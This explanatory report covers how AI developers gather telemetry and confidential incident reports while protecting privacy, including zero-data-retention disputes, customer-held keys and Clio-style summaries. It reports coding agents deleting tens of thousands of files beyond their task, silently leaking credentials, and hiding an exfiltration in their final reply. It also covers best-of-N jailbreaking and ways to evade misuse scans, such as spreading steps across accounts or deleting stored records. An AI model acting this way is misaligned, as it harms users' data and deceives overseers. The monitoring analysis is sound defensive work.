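# Private telemetry and confidential incident reports from deployed AI systems

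## What developers want to learn and what must stay hidden

Private telemetry and confidential incident reporting help an AI developer, the company that trains a model, learn how people use the model and what goes wrong, without exposing the people in the records. Telemetry is usage data that deployed software routinely sends back. An incident report describes one event in which an AI system did harm, nearly did harm, or was misused. Both are harder for AI than for most software because the data consists of conversations. People type in symptoms, dismissal letters and company source code, and a record that would explain a failure usually contains this kind of sensitive material.

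### Totals and single events

Developers normally combine telemetry into totals. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for running AI models on local devices, lists typical contents: how often a model loads, how fast it runs, how long the queries are, and how often users leave feedback. Developers don't need to know who typed a particular query to plan capacity.

Incident reports are useful because they keep details that totals leave out. In one recent case, a programmer asked a coding agent, a model that can run commands and change files, to copy some files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent deleted 48,218 of the live files in under two minutes. The test folder held 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to another place on the disk, and the agent's clean-up followed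 them back to the originals. A weekly total would count this as one incident and omit the junctions, which an engineer would need to know about to prevent another.

For that kind of reconstruction, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, want investigators to have the exchanges between user and system, the actions the agent took, any changes to its task or permissions, and the organisation's own record of safeguards and approvals. A useful incident report is therefore intrusive, because it includes nearly the whole transcript and some of the customer's paperwork.

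Some events also trigger a legal duty to tell the authorities. The EU AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both laws mostly cover harm that has already happened, though California's also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. A near miss may well fall outside both laws, so a developer that wants to learn from near misses depends on voluntary reports.

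Automated monitoring does not remove that dependence. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Deletions made up 39% of the harmful operations. Where the user's awareness was known, 10% of users noticed the harm only later and 8% never did, typically because the agent had silently leaked their credentials. The reports came mostly from GitHub issues, forums and social media, so they can't show how often such harm occurs, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without trouble. Telemetry could supply that rate.

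### A case with three questions

Suppose a developer offers its model in three places: a public chat app, an account that a hospital has bought for its staff, and a phone app. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that builds the model into its own service and so stands between the users and the developer. In one week, 1,000,000 people use the three services and have one conversation each. An agent deletes files without permission in 300 of these conversations, and in one an agent helps somebody with a potentially catastrophic act, such as a step towards a biological weapon.

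The developer asks three questions:

1. How many deletions were there?
2. What happened in one of them?
3. Is the same person behind several?

Reading a sample of conversations is an obvious but poor method. If staff read a random 1%, they would intrude on 10,000 people and find about three deletions. They would then estimate 300 deletions in total, but by chance they could easily have found one or five and estimated 100 or 500. They would also have a 99% chance of missing the catastrophic conversation.

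The third question matters even when there are as many users as conversations, because a "user" in such figures is an account or a device, and one person can hold many. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities on a large scale. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, from over 3,500 accounts that it described as fraudulent. At the peak of nearly three million exchanges a day, this comes to about 850 per account, which a busy company's software might also produce. The pattern appears only when somebody links the accounts. Likewise, if the 300 deletions affected 300 separate people, the agent probably has a fault, but if one person's accounts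 produced 200 of them, the developer should look at that person's set-up, or at whether they are attacking the system.

The hardest test of any design is the catastrophic conversation, which does not appear in any of the three questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas, including biological misuse. In each case the company disrupted the activity and, where appropriate, passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners. It could not have done either with only a total, because someone has to know which account to close. Some privacy methods also hide single cases on purpose. The main example is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a published figure.

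### Who might learn what

The user is the first person to protect, and not only from the developer. A hospital clerk who wants to report that an agent wiped a folder may have broken a rule by giving the agent access to it, and she may fear her employer more than any AI company. Her conversation also mentions the patients in the folder and perhaps a colleague she blames. These people never opened an account, so they have no setting for opting out of data collection.

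The hospital has its own secrets and a duty to protect those of its patients. Even routine telemetry can cause trouble. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* warns of contractual problems with customers in regulated industries, and of usage patterns that expose individuals. If only one device on a ward is active at three in the morning, for example, a chart of query lengths by hour shows one nurse's activity at that time. If the clerk's report passes through the hospital's systems, the hospital may also learn more than she would like.

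Users' data may also need protection from the developer. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six US developers as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, some kept chats indefinitely, and the material could include health and biometric information and uploaded files. Such a company has its own interest in the data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that draws usage totals from people's devices. It is accordingly designed on the assumption that the operator itself may try to observe the processing or interfere with it, and it is meant to show the provider only totals, never a single record. The developer's staff are a separate worry, because an honest company can employ a curious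 or careless person.

Courts can order a company to hand over any data it holds and can read, whatever it promised its users, and thieves can take the same data without an order. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) uses "attacker" for those who act without authorisation and "observer" for parties who have at least tacit permission to see the data. Most of the parties in the hospital case are observers. Ordinary security design protects the line between the two ends of a conversation and assumes that the ends themselves have not been compromised, which is not good enough for privacy. Even when a message is encrypted, its size and timing may be enough for the hospital's network staff to work out that the clerk sent a report.

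### Four properties that can come apart

Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see the information. Anonymity means that an observer cannot pick a person out of a group whose members look the same, called the anonymity set. Unlinkability means that an observer cannot tell whether two reports come from the same person. De-identified data are records with names and other direct identifiers removed. This is the weakest of the four protections because the rest of the record may still identify the person.

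Suppose the clerk encrypts her report so that only the developer's safety team can read it, and sends it from her work address. The content is confidential, but she is not anonymous. Cooper and colleagues call this identity confidentiality, where only the recipient can tell who the person is. A confidential report offers this protection, since the recipient may know the sender but must not reveal her. If she instead posts the story on a public forum from a throwaway account, everybody can read it but nobody can tell which of the hospital's staff wrote it, so she has anonymity without confidentiality. A report is anonymous in the strict sense when even its recipient cannot identify the sender.

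Anonymity also depends on who is looking. To the developer, the clerk may be one of a million users, but the hospital can see in its network log which computer opened the forum.

If the phone app attaches the same random number to every report from one device, the developer can see that five reports share a number but cannot tell whose it is. The sender is anonymous, but her reports are linkable. Her anonymity tends not to last, because each report adds a detail (a ward, a night shift, a make of scanner) until only one person fits them all. If every report instead carries a new number, the content of one may still identify her, while a less detailed one stays unconnected to her. She has then lost her anonymity in the first report, but the two reports remain unlinkable.

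De-identification is the safeguard that fails most often, because the text itself can identify people. King and colleagues found that Amazon made users' shared chats available for search engines to index, with the users' names removed. A neighbour could still identify a user whose chat describes an illness, a street and an employer. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information even from data that organisations had pseudonymised or aggregated. In the case of the 48,218 files, the agent's confession included the programmer's first name, so deleting the account details would not have anonymised the transcript.

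### What the recipient needs

The reports are hard to hide because someone has to use them. The recipient needs them to be true and needs some protection against receiving too many, and often has to ask the sender a follow-up question.

*FLARE-AI* (2026) lists several existing channels: a Google form for security flaws in its AI products, with rewards; an OpenAI form for content that breaks its policies; a Mozilla bounty platform for AI flaws; and the AI Incident Database, which gathers incidents from news media. But anyone can submit a false report through a web form. A competitor or a customer who wants a refund can invent a deletion, and a thousand invented reports would bury the 300 real ones. Follow-up matters because first accounts are thin, and nobody would think to ask about junctions before reading that a clean-up had gone wrong. The European Commission's draft templates let the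 first report give a likely cause and leave the definitive one for the final report.

The simplest ways to verify reports, limit flooding and ask follow-up questions all conflict with keeping the sender hidden. A developer would check a report against the log of the sender's account, accept only one report from each known person, and keep an address for further questions.

Still, a useful report can be very small. In an experiment in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), an agent sent a planted secret to an outside web address and did not mention the request in its final reply. The incident summary gave the provider the conversation's ID and the unexpected destination, but not the secret or the full conversation. That is enough to begin an investigation. This privacy is limited, though, because a provider that has kept its conversations can use the ID to find the full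 conversation and the account it came from.

### Keys, signatures, hashes and false identities

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret value, can restore it. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys: a public key that anyone may know and use to encrypt, and a private key that is needed to decrypt. The guideline on cryptography from NIST, the US standards institute, requires that nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. The clerk could therefore encrypt a report with a key published on the safety team's website, and the hospital could carry it without being able to read it. Whoever holds the private key can read the report, so the protection depends on who that is.

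Digital signatures use such a key pair the other way round. The signer applies the private key to a text, and anyone with the public key can check that this signer signed it and that nobody has changed it since. A certificate, itself signed by a trusted party, ties the public key to a named owner. Signatures make reports hard to forge, but they also link each report to a signer.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. No one can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, or two inputs that give the same output. A developer could keep only the hash of a conversation and later check whether a user's transcript matches the original. But hashing is a poor way to hide names, because anyone with a hospital's staff directory, for example, can hash every name in it and look for a match.

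In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Someone with 3,000 fake phones could turn the developer's count of 300 deletions into 3,300. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a logically centralised authority, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, but anonymous reporting has the same problem, because someone has to vouch that the senders are different people, and whoever vouches tends to know who they are.

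Encryption can also weaken over time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. This hardly matters for a weekly count of deletions, but a sealed report that names the person in the catastrophic conversation could still do damage in ten years, so it needs post-quantum encryption from the day it is sealed.

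### Which design answers which question

Most designs take on one or two of the developer's questions and leave the rest alone.

| Design | How many deletions? | What happened in one? | Same person behind several? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations, readable by whoever holds the keys | Yes, for the key holder | Yes, for the key holder | Often, through account records |
| Summaries written by a language model | Roughly | In general terms | No |
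| Differential privacy | Yes, with deliberate error | No | No |
| Secret sharing (each report split between servers) | Yes | No | No |
| Trusted execution environments (hardware that shuts out its own operator) | Yes | No | No |
| Reports that nobody can trace to their sender | No | Yes | No, by design |
| Proof that a reported conversation took place | No | Yes, with evidence | No |
| Confidential reports through an intermediary | Only those reported | Yes | The intermediary may know |
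| Escrow (sealed reports that open on a stated condition) | No | Once the condition holds | If a match between reports is the condition |

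## Who keeps the conversations and who holds the keys

In the simplest design, the developer stores every conversation on its own servers with the account it came from, lets a few employees read it under written rules, and deletes it after a set time, often 30 days. In the hospital case, this lets the developer answer all three questions. A program can search the logs and count the 300 deletions, an engineer can read one of those conversations to see what the agent did, and the account records show whether several came from the same customer. The logs also contain the catastrophic conversation, and the developer can close the account it came from.

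The drawback is that the developer accumulates many private conversations. At a million conversations a week, a 30-day rule leaves about 4.3 million on its disks at any time, and almost none of them matter to anybody's safety. The access rules and the deletion date are the developer's promises about its own conduct, and they hold only as long as nobody outside the company can override or get around them.

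### How stored conversations get out

A court overrode one such promise in 2025. The New York Times and other newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement complained that it was deleting chats that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but for more than four months it could not do so for its consumer services or for ordinary use of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. According to OpenAI, the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI continued to hold the data it had already preserved.

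The newspapers also asked to read 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. The two sides then disagreed over whether the newspapers should get the whole sample or only the chats that a search linked to their articles. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million in de-identified form, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. He noted that users had sent their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, and he accepted de-identification and a protective order as sufficient safeguards. But each log is a complete conversation, so removing the names does not reliably hide the user. These users had done nothing to attract a court's attention, and their chats became evidence because OpenAI had them.

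Attackers can target whichever company holding a copy of the data has the weakest security. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics firm that tracked use of OpenAI's website for API customers, and exported a dataset. OpenAI told its customers on 26 November that the data included names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account identifiers, but no chats, API requests, passwords or API keys, and it stopped using Mixpanel. If the hospital's data were stolen this way, the thief would learn which administrator runs its AI account and could send her a convincing fake security notice. Zero data retention would not have helped, because it covers prompts and responses, and Mixpanel held telemetry.

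On many chatbot sites, information about conversations leaves the user's browser for outside companies before the developer's rules on logs apply. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, opened accounts on 20 chatbot websites, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each and recorded the traffic. Seventeen sites shared information with at least one outside company. Three of them (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable pieces of both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, which records what appears on a visitor's screen so the site's owner can replay the visit. Clarity's recordings also included the user's name and email address from the page. Fifteen sites passed on the conversation's web address or identifier, often because a standard advertising tag reports the address of the page it is on. An identifier contains no conversation text, but it lets the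 recipient connect later information to the same chat.

The privacy policies of Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn name some recipients of data but omit Clarity. In the private mode that seven of the sites offered, Jazlan and colleagues saw no content or identity reach a third party. They tested one prompt in one browser and no phone apps, so the results don't cover the phone app in the hospital case. Most of the leaks came from settings the provider could change, for example by masking the conversation in the screen recording. But a developer that deletes its own logs on day 30 does not delete Clarity's copy.

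### Zero data retention and the dispute of 2026

With zero data retention (ZDR), the developer processes a request, returns the answer and keeps neither. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's staff cannot review the content afterwards, and the company does not train on it unless the customer opts in.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic still stores content when it must do so to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that check exchanges for forbidden uses. A file that a customer uploads for reuse stays until the customer deletes it. ZDR covers the API and coding tools that run on a company's API key, but not the chat product that Anthropic sells to workplaces, unless Anthropic and the customer agree otherwise. If the hospital's programmers used the API and its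 clerks used the chat product, only the programmers would have ZDR by default. OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material because US law requires it to report such material. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask also about metadata, safety signals and which jurisdictions could gain access to the machines.

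Anthropic withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) for its strongest models on 9 June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps the prompts and outputs of Mythos-class models, which include Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for 30 days. The change affected organisations that had ZDR, since Anthropic already stored consumers' chats. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless a system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. The legal exception would presumably cover a preservation order like Judge Wang's.

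Customers objected mainly because they have obligations of their own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists their concerns. A business that adds another firm to those holding its data may have to notify all its customers and update contracts. Rules limit who may look at privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so an AI company's staff can't review them. Some customers doubted that Anthropic's automated monitoring would meet their regulators' standards. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company called the policy essential against attacks that span multiple requests and predicted that it would be unpopular and could damage the business if competitors did not follow.

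They did not follow. On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing and presented it as the way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal read this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Eligible customers would get ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. A public beta followed in the last week of November. Both companies' designs let the customer keep the conversations and let the developer's software search them.

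### From the conversation to the alert

With Private Safety Processing, the hospital's requests still go to OpenAI's model, and the existing checks still examine each interaction on its own. If the hospital is a ZDR customer, the content then stays on infrastructure that the hospital controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which its own servers store the content, encrypted with keys that the hospital controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In both versions, an automated system looks for patterns across related interactions, such as repeated probing of the safeguards or an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop. If it finds one, the hospital receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives the category and severity of the suspected activity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff do not see the conversation unless the hospital chooses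 to share it in an appeal.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, but none seems to have appeared by early December. A Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), dates the start of the rollout to September. Without the white paper, outsiders cannot check where the scanning software runs, how it obtains the hospital's key, or which interactions it treats as related. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* points out that OpenAI has also given little detail on false positives. If the software wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, the million conversations in the worked case would produce about 100 false alerts alongside the single genuine catastrophic one. Someone who sees only a category and a severity would have little basis for telling them apart.

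EFS also starts with a request that the model answers in readable form. Anthropic or its cloud partner then transfers the prompt and response to storage in the customer's own cloud account. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither keeps a copy after the transfer. The customer encrypts the records with its own keys and sets the access rules. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, customers must still keep the records for 30 days, and Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs, occasionally scans them for 15 minutes at a time. The software checks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.

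When the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can fetch from its storage or feed into its existing alarm system. Pogorelec reports that a Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses, while Metz describes the alert as giving details about the related transcripts. Both would be true if the Safety Case pointed to the stored records. The September announcement mentioned only flags sent to the customer. Metz reports that by November, Anthropic was also to receive an alert, but without access to the data behind it.

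| | Anthropic's rule of June | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content rests | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | With the customer, or with OpenAI (in development) | In the customer's cloud account |
| Whose keys encrypt it | The provider's, or the customer's as an option | The customer's | The customer's |
| Who or what can read it | Software, and approved reviewers after a flag | Software | Software |
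| What the developer receives | The flagged conversation | Category and severity | An alert without the conversation |
| What the customer receives | Access logs, as an option | The full alert | A Safety Case |

The last column assumes that the customer has turned on customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. Anthropic made these separate options, so a hospital that wants all three has to choose each one.

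### How a customer-managed key works

Cloud services usually protect stored data with envelope encryption, which uses two layers of keys. The hospital creates a master key, K, in a key management service (KMS), a system that creates and guards keys, and K never leaves it. When a program wants to store a conversation M, it asks the KMS for a fresh random data key, D. The KMS returns D in two forms, one readable and one that it has encrypted, or "wrapped", with K. The program encrypts M with D, stores the result beside the wrapped key, and wipes the readable D from its memory. The disk now holds two items:

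Enc_D(M) and Enc_K(D)

To read the conversation later, a program sends Enc_K(D) to the KMS. The KMS checks the hospital's rules on who may use K, records the request, and returns D if the rules allow it. The program can then decrypt M. The hospital relies entirely on this step to control its stored conversations and to record who has been reading them.

Rotation means replacing the master key K at intervals, so that a stolen key opens fewer records. Because there are two layers of keys, the KMS only has to unwrap each data key with the old master key and wrap it again with the new one, and the conversations stay unchanged. For a million conversations of 20 kilobytes each, it processes about 32 megabytes of keys instead of 20 gigabytes of text. Some services keep the old master key for old records, so rotation limits the damage only for new ones. Rotation also doesn't protect conversations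 that a thief has already decrypted and copied.

The hospital can cut off the developer's access by removing the developer's permission to use K. Any new request to unwrap a data key then fails, so the developer immediately loses the ability to decrypt stored conversations, except with data keys that a program has already unwrapped. Those keys work until the program discards them, and any readable copies stay readable. Revocation also prevents the misuse scan from reading the stored conversations, so the developer has to decide in advance whether to keep serving a customer whose records it can no longer check.

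Losing K is worse, because nobody can recover the data keys without it. Some operators destroy keys on purpose to erase data quickly. When K is destroyed by accident, the hospital loses the transcripts it would need to investigate a deletion or appeal against a suspension. Amazon's key service waits at least seven days before destroying a master key, so that the owner can cancel.

A customer-managed key protects well against anyone who obtains only the stored records. A burglar who copies the disks or a curious employee at the developer would have only ciphertext, the encrypted form of the conversations. If a court orders the developer to hand over the hospital's stored conversations, the developer can surrender only ciphertext. The court can still turn to the hospital, which has the key, but the hospital then knows about the demand and can contest it.

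The key protects much less while the software is running. An ordinary model needs readable text, so the developer's software reads each message when a clerk types it, and the misuse scan reads it again from storage. Both times, the hospital relies on the developer's code not to keep the text. An update could make the code keep more, by mistake or on purpose. A court could also order the developer to start copying messages as they pass through, much as Judge Wang made OpenAI keep material that it would otherwise have deleted. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali's talk on OpenAI's work in this area, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open challenges. The key also doesn't cover the safety signals. The developer can read a flag for biological misuse, and if the hospital studies infectious diseases, that flag may disclose something about its research.

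Closing the gap requires hardware that hides the plaintext from its own operator and receives the key only after proving which program it runs. OpenAI began testing this with a few business customers in late November under the name Private Inference. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, OpenAI had not disclosed how the test works or who is taking part.

### Does catching misuse require stored conversations?

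Both companies justify their systems with much the same argument, which has four premises:

1. Some serious misuse consists of steps that look harmless one at a time.
2. Software that judges each interaction alone and then forgets it will miss such misuse.
3. The steps may lie days apart and in different accounts, so the software needs a record that spans both.
4. The record has to contain the conversations themselves.

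Somebody therefore has to store conversations for a meaningful period and correlate them. Anthropic also assumed in its June policy that the developer or its cloud partner must do this.

The companies have good examples of steps that look harmless. Axios reports one from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which a person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

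Suppose an attack takes five steps, each a question that 2% of a million accounts ask in any month for ordinary reasons. An alarm on any one question would flag 20,000 accounts. An alarm that required all five would flag 0.02⁵ × 1,000,000, or about 0.003 accounts, if the questions were independent. They are not, because a hospital's own security team, for example, asks all five in the course of its work. Correlating the questions therefore flags far fewer accounts, but the innocent people still flagged are mostly professionals whose work resembles an attack and whose conversations an employer would least like a stranger to read.

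Single checks miss less of this misuse than claimed, because a language model has no memory between API calls and the customer's software normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. A check on the latest message can therefore cover everything earlier in that session, and this often covers long agent tasks. To avoid this, the attacker has to start a new session, which is easy, or change accounts. "Best-of-N" jailbreaking, one of the examples in Anthropic's policy, starts hundreds of new sessions with slight variations of one prompt, in the hope that one gets through.

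It is harder to decide how long records should be kept and how many accounts they should cover. An attacker who waits 31 days between steps escapes a 30-day window, and neither company's announcement gives figures on how many attacks a month of records reveals that a week would miss. Coverage is the bigger problem for the new designs. A developer that holds all the logs can directly compare accounts like those that Anthropic linked to Alibaba. If each customer keeps its conversations in its own storage, a scan of the hospital's records covers only the hospital's accounts. An attacker who puts each of the five steps in a different company's account leaves one ordinary question in each store. The developer could still compare alerts, but there may be none, because no single store contains the pattern. The published descriptions of EFS and Private Safety Processing do not explain how, or whether,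 the software compares conversations between customers. This is a large omission, because Anthropic's September announcement gives correlation across accounts as the reason for storing data.

The most questionable premise is that the record must contain the conversations. Software could instead keep short notes on each interaction, such as "asked about a weakness in named software", and raise an alarm when the notes together suggest misuse. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR customers. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who accepts part of Anthropic's case, since a system must remember something to detect behaviour over time. But he adds that security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation, and he sees verification as the difficulty.

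Notes record only what somebody thought to look for, so when investigators learn of a new method of attack, they cannot search last month's conversations for it. Notes are also poor evidence, because if one is wrong, the customer has nothing to refute it with. These are reasons for somebody to keep the text, but not necessarily the developer, as Anthropic conceded when it moved the text to its customers. In the meantime, it had also offered eligible customers ZDR on the same models, so it evidently judged the risk bearable for a few months with customers it had vetted.

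The developer loses the ability to investigate. In Gogia's summary, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. He thinks ZDR moves forensic work to the customer without reducing it. A large bank has people for that work, but a small clinic may have nobody who knows what to do with a Safety Case.

Under the new arrangements, the developer would learn little about the 300 deletions. If the scan counts an unauthorised deletion as an agent exceeding its instructions, the developer might be able to estimate the total from the alerts. It would learn about the Windows junctions only if a customer chose to share a transcript. A customer could check whether one of its own people was behind several deletions, but not whether the same person had an account elsewhere.

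### When the customer is the abuser

Giving the customer the records and the keys makes sense if the customer and the developer want the same thing, as they do when a thief uses a hospital clerk's stolen password. The hospital's security team receives the alert, opens the transcripts, recognises that the clerk was on leave, and locks the account. Misuse by an insider is similar, unless the insider is the administrator who receives the alerts.

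If the customer is a front for a group seeking help with a biological weapon, the September description of EFS leaves a gap. Flags go to the customer, whose staff handle them, so only the group would learn of the misuse. It would also learn from the alert which of its methods the software had recognised. Under the November version, Anthropic receives a copy of the alert, which fixes the most serious part of this problem. OpenAI planned from the start to receive its own signal. Either company can then close the account.

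The group can also interfere before there is an alert. It controls the storage and the keys, so it might delete or rewrite a conversation before the next scan, or revoke the scanner's permission to use the master key. The Stack reported in September that customers would keep the data under their own retention policies, which would have made early deletion easy, but the beta requires them to keep it for 30 days. The developer can enforce such a rule only if it notices when a customer breaks it. If it kept a hash of each conversation, the scan could detect missing or altered records, and the developer could suspend the account when that happened or when the key service denied the scanner access. Neither company has said publicly whether it does this.

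Suppose the scan does work and reports high-severity biological misuse. The developer still has no transcript, so it cannot tell whether the group got dangerous help or is a vaccine laboratory that triggered a false alarm. The group can choose harmless conversations to support an appeal, and matching hashes would prove only that those conversations are genuine. If the developer informs the police, it can give them the customer's name, the category and the time. The police can demand the records from the group, but by then the group may have destroyed the master key, making the records unreadable. The evidence would then survive only if someone else held a share of the key or a second copy of the text.

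Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could have opened that conversation on the day it was flagged, but Anthropic also stored every honest hospital's conversations on the same terms. With customer-held keys, most of the protection against a dishonest customer comes from the developer deciding who is eligible before the first message, and both companies limit their schemes to eligible organisations. A front organisation that passes this vetting faces only the automated checks. An ordinary user of the consumer app remains much easier to investigate, because the developer stores their chats and can read them.

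## Summaries written by a language model

A developer that stores consumer chats in readable form can still decide who reads them. Staff cannot read a million conversations a week, and each one they opened would expose a user. In Clio, a system Anthropic announced in December 2024, Claude reads the conversations, and analysts see only short descriptions of large groups of them, with the number of conversations in each. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or about $500 for the full week in the worked case.

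Summaries written by a language model protect users from curious employees and from anyone who reads the published results. They don't protect users from a court order or a thief, because the developer still holds the original text. The summarising model would have to run in protected hardware to keep the text from the operator as well.

### From a conversation to a line in a list

Clio first extracts facts about each conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. An ordinary program works out some of them, such as the number of messages. For the rest, a small, cheap model answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions forbid names, places and all other proper nouns, as well as phone numbers and email addresses. If a user pasted in a dismissal letter from a named employer, the facet should be something like "the user asked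 for advice on contesting a dismissal".

Clio then groups similar extracts. A second program turns each extract into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means places a set number of centre points among these lists, assigns each extract to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the middle of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of groups because abusers could use it to work out how much traffic they can send before that traffic forms its own group.

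Next, Clio discards every group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model receives 50 random extracts from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it. The model writes a title of up to ten words and a two-sentence description that distinguishes the group, again under instructions to leave out anything private. Clio also sorts the groups into broader categories so that analysts can browse them.

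Finally, another model scores each title and description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could identify one person or a handful, and a 2 means it could identify a particular company, school or community. A 3 means it might narrow the search to a few thousand people, and a 5 means it contains no identifying detail. Clio removes groups that score 1 or 2. The scale measures how identifiable the text is, not how sensitive it is. In one example Anthropic gives the scoring model, a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5 because nothing in it identifies anyone.

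Tamkin and colleagues considered formal guarantees such as differential privacy, but found them difficult to apply to free text. They instead rely on several imperfect layers of privacy protection and test how much private information gets through. Google's later system, Urania, provides a formal guarantee for the same task.

### Anthropic's own tests

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics and then let Clio sort them. Clio placed 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about troubling subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it placed 84% correctly. They also checked Clio's extracts from 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the extract left some topics out.

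These figures measure how well Clio recognises topics, not how well it detects unauthorised deletions. The programmer whose 48,218 files disappeared had asked an agent to copy and repair them, so Clio would have grouped that conversation with other requests about files. To count deletions, the developer would have to add a question such as "did the agent delete anything without permission?" Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that nobody validated Clio on questions that ask the model to judge an AI's behaviour, and that the published accuracy figures do not apply to them. Claude also tends to find a fault when the question assumes that there is one. If it wrongly answered yes for one harmless conversation in 1,000, the million conversations would produce about 1,000 false reports of deletions on top of the 300 real ones.

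The size of the sample also matters, because Clio drops groups below a minimum size. Clio normally works on a random sample, and a sample of 100,000 from the worked case would contain about 30 deletions. If the minimum were 50, the analysts would see none of them.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy on 5,000 real conversations, using the scoring model to rate the text at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. This fell to about 1.5% after the first extraction, and no final group description scored below 4. They also tested the scoring model on 1,237 examples, about half of which they had altered to include invented private details, and it rated 98% correctly.

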